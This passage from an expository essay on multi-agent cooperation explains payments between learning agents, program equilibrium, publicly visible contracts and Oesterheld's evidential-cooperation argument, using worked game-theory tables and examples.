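|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Only Principal 1 | Player 1 defects, Player 2 cooperates | 1.9, 1.1 |
| Both | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |

If both principals pay, the payments cancel out and the incentives are the same as under a contract with a fine of 1.1. A principal that stops paying gets 1.1 instead of 2, and no other change to its payments can raise its payoff by more than 0.1.

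Payments between self-interested players don't always lead to the highest total payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma from Kolumbus and colleagues, the players' payoffs are unequal and mutual defection gives each player 1/3. Payments lead to one of two equilibria, with totals of 2 and 1. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two players, neither is worse off in an equilibrium with payments than if nobody paid, because a player can always return what it receives and stop paying. The proof doesn't extend to larger groups, where payments between other players may harm a player who can't cancel them.

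People outside the game can also lose. Kolumbus and colleagues studied auctions in which automated bidders compete repeatedly for one item. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidder who values the item most can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero, and the seller then gets almost nothing.

Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and the item is worth 1 to the first bidder and 0.5 to the second. Without payments between them, the first gains about 0.5 per auction and the second gains nothing. If the first pays the second 0.25 each time the second bids zero, their gains rise to about 0.56 and 0.25, at the seller's expense. The payments raise the bidders' joint payoff, as principals with a common objective would want, but antitrust law restricts such payments between competitors in ordinary markets.

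This method also needs a form of commitment. The payment rules stay fixed while the agents learn, and the agents always pay what they owe. In a single round, a principal that could withhold payment would do so once the other side had cooperated.

### Programs that read each other

Agents that can inspect each other before they act can make cooperation conditional in a single round. Suppose each player of Game 1 submits a program that can read the other's code, and both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is what Moshe Tennenholtz named a program equilibrium in 2004.

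The threat doesn't require patience, because the response to a selfish program comes in the same round. It also doesn't require anyone to be willing to punish, because the program carries out the response automatically.

However, the rule is as strict as the one that failed in the Coin Game. A program with one extra space counts as different, so two players with the same intentions might both get 1. Running the other program and copying what it does seems more sensible, but if both programs do this, each waits for the other and neither ever acts.

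They can avoid the loop if each program cooperates unconditionally with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends, after about ten steps on average, at a program that cooperates unconditionally. Every program before it copies that move, so the two always cooperate, even if different people wrote them. A program that always defects against one of these gets 3 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, and no program can average more than 2.

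Inspection doesn't determine which programs the players write. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium in Game 1. In Game 2, one pair of programs could meet at B if they match, and another pair could meet at S. Kolumbus and colleagues note that program equilibrium allows a broad range of outcomes, only some of them cooperative. The principals still need a welfare function to choose among these outcomes.

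They also need to be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. Dai considered this check harder than supervising the construction of a new agent. Even code they can read may be hard to understand. A two-line rule is easy to follow, but a large neural network consists of numbers, and they may not be able to tell from those what it will do.

### Contracts that everyone can see

Human agents can't submit their source code, but their employers can publish their contracts. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied this kind of delegation in 1991. For a single round of Game 1, suppose each principal pays its agent in proportion to its own payoff, but never for more than 2. In the same units, an agent then earns:

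| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 2 | 1 |

An agent that expects cooperation gains nothing by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If Principal 2 removes the cap from its own agent's contract, that agent will defect. Principal 1's agent reads the new contract and defects too, which leaves Principal 2 with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. This happens even though neither contract mentions the other, because each agent responds to what the other will do.

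This equilibrium is fragile because an agent under the cap loses nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so the slightest doubt that the other agent will cooperate makes it defect. Principal 1 could make the equilibrium less fragile by giving its agent only 1.9 when Principal 1 gets 3. The agent would then cooperate if it were at least 10/11 sure that the other agent would. But Principal 2 could exploit this by openly instructing its agent to defect with probability 1/11, which would give Principal 2 an average of about 2.09.

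Public contracts help only if there are no private ones. A principal could publish a capped contract and secretly promise its agent a bonus for defecting, which brings back the problem of selfish agents that nobody can observe.

### Similar reasoners who never meet

Players may be able to cooperate without inspecting, paying or punishing each other if they make decisions in the same way. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect.

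Now suppose all twenty know they think alike. A person who reasons their way to cooperation then has evidence that the others will reason the same way. Hofstadter called this superrationality. It is easiest to accept when the players are exact copies in exactly the same situation, because they can't decide differently from one another.

The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. In causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. A player's choice doesn't cause the others to cooperate, so this theory recommends defecting. In evidential decision theory, it also matters what the choice indicates about everything else, including the other players. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent gave the causal answer to the best-known test case, and about 20 percent gave the other answer.

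Even on the evidential view, the players have to be quite similar for cooperation to make sense. Suppose one player in Game 1 thinks the other will cooperate with probability r if the first cooperates, and with probability s if the first defects. Cooperating is then worth 2r and defecting is worth 1 + 2s, so the first player should cooperate only if r exceeds s by more than 0.5. In the twenty-person game, a difference of about 0.13 is enough, because each person has much more to gain from the others' cooperation.

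Other information can stop a player's choice from being evidence of what the others will do. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is almost always right tells each player how the others will vote. Players then learn almost nothing new from their own choices, so everyone defects and all are worse off than if the postal worker had kept quiet. People usually know a good deal about those they deal with, and Oesterheld thinks the argument rarely applies on Earth. He applies it instead to civilizations so far apart that they can never interact. If the universe is large enough, some of their inhabitants probably think about such problems the way we do. These civilizations can't help each other directly, but each can do things in its own region that others would value.

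In the simplest version, every decision-maker can produce either a benefit b for its own goals or a benefit c for each of k others chosen at random. If all make the same choice and the situation is symmetrical, helping gives each an average of kc. Each should therefore help if kc is greater than b, even if those it helps give it nothing in return.

Few real situations are symmetrical, so the parties need a common standard for what counts as helping. Oesterheld gives an example with three players who own cakes and can send each other pieces but can't talk:

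| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla |
| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry |

If the players keep what they have, their payoffs are 3, 3 and 1. If Player 1 instead had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, Player 2 had one strawberry cake and Player 3 had two vanilla cakes, their payoffs would be 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and the players have no way to settle on one.

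Oesterheld proposes that all players maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. A condition much like Harsanyi's leads to a sum of this form but does not determine the weights, and would even let each player give itself all the weight. Oesterheld argues that players should not favour themselves, because a player who does so has evidence that similar players are doing the same. He therefore recommends impartial weights that give everyone the same gain from cooperating.

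The objection is that some parties may gain nothing by joining. If the three players maximize the sum of the values in the table, all the strawberry cakes go to Player 2 and all the vanilla cakes to Player 1. Those two get 8 each, and Player 3 ends up with 0 instead of the 1 it started with. Player 3's cooperation may be excellent evidence that the others will cooperate too, but that gives Player 3 no reason to join if it doesn't benefit from their cooperation.

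Giving Player 3 more weight doesn't fully solve this. If Player 3 has twice the weight of the others, a vanilla cake counts for 2 whether Player 1 or Player 3 gets it. Every division of the four vanilla cakes between them then has the same score, including some that leave Player 3 with nothing. The players can't talk to each other to agree on a division.

A rule that benefits most parties may not benefit one with unusual goals. If a party is only a tenth as likely as the average to receive help, it gains from cooperating only when kc is more than ten times b. A party whose goals concern only its own region gains nothing from what distant strangers do.

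Oesterheld also argues that people should decide as they would have wanted to before they learned facts that now tempt them to refuse. In his example, an infallible predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average, so Oesterheld thinks you should pay even after you see tails. By the same reasoning, Player 3 should join if it would have agreed before it knew which cakes it would own and which it would like. Player 3 must accept more here than that its choice is evidence about the others, because it already knows that it will lose by joining.
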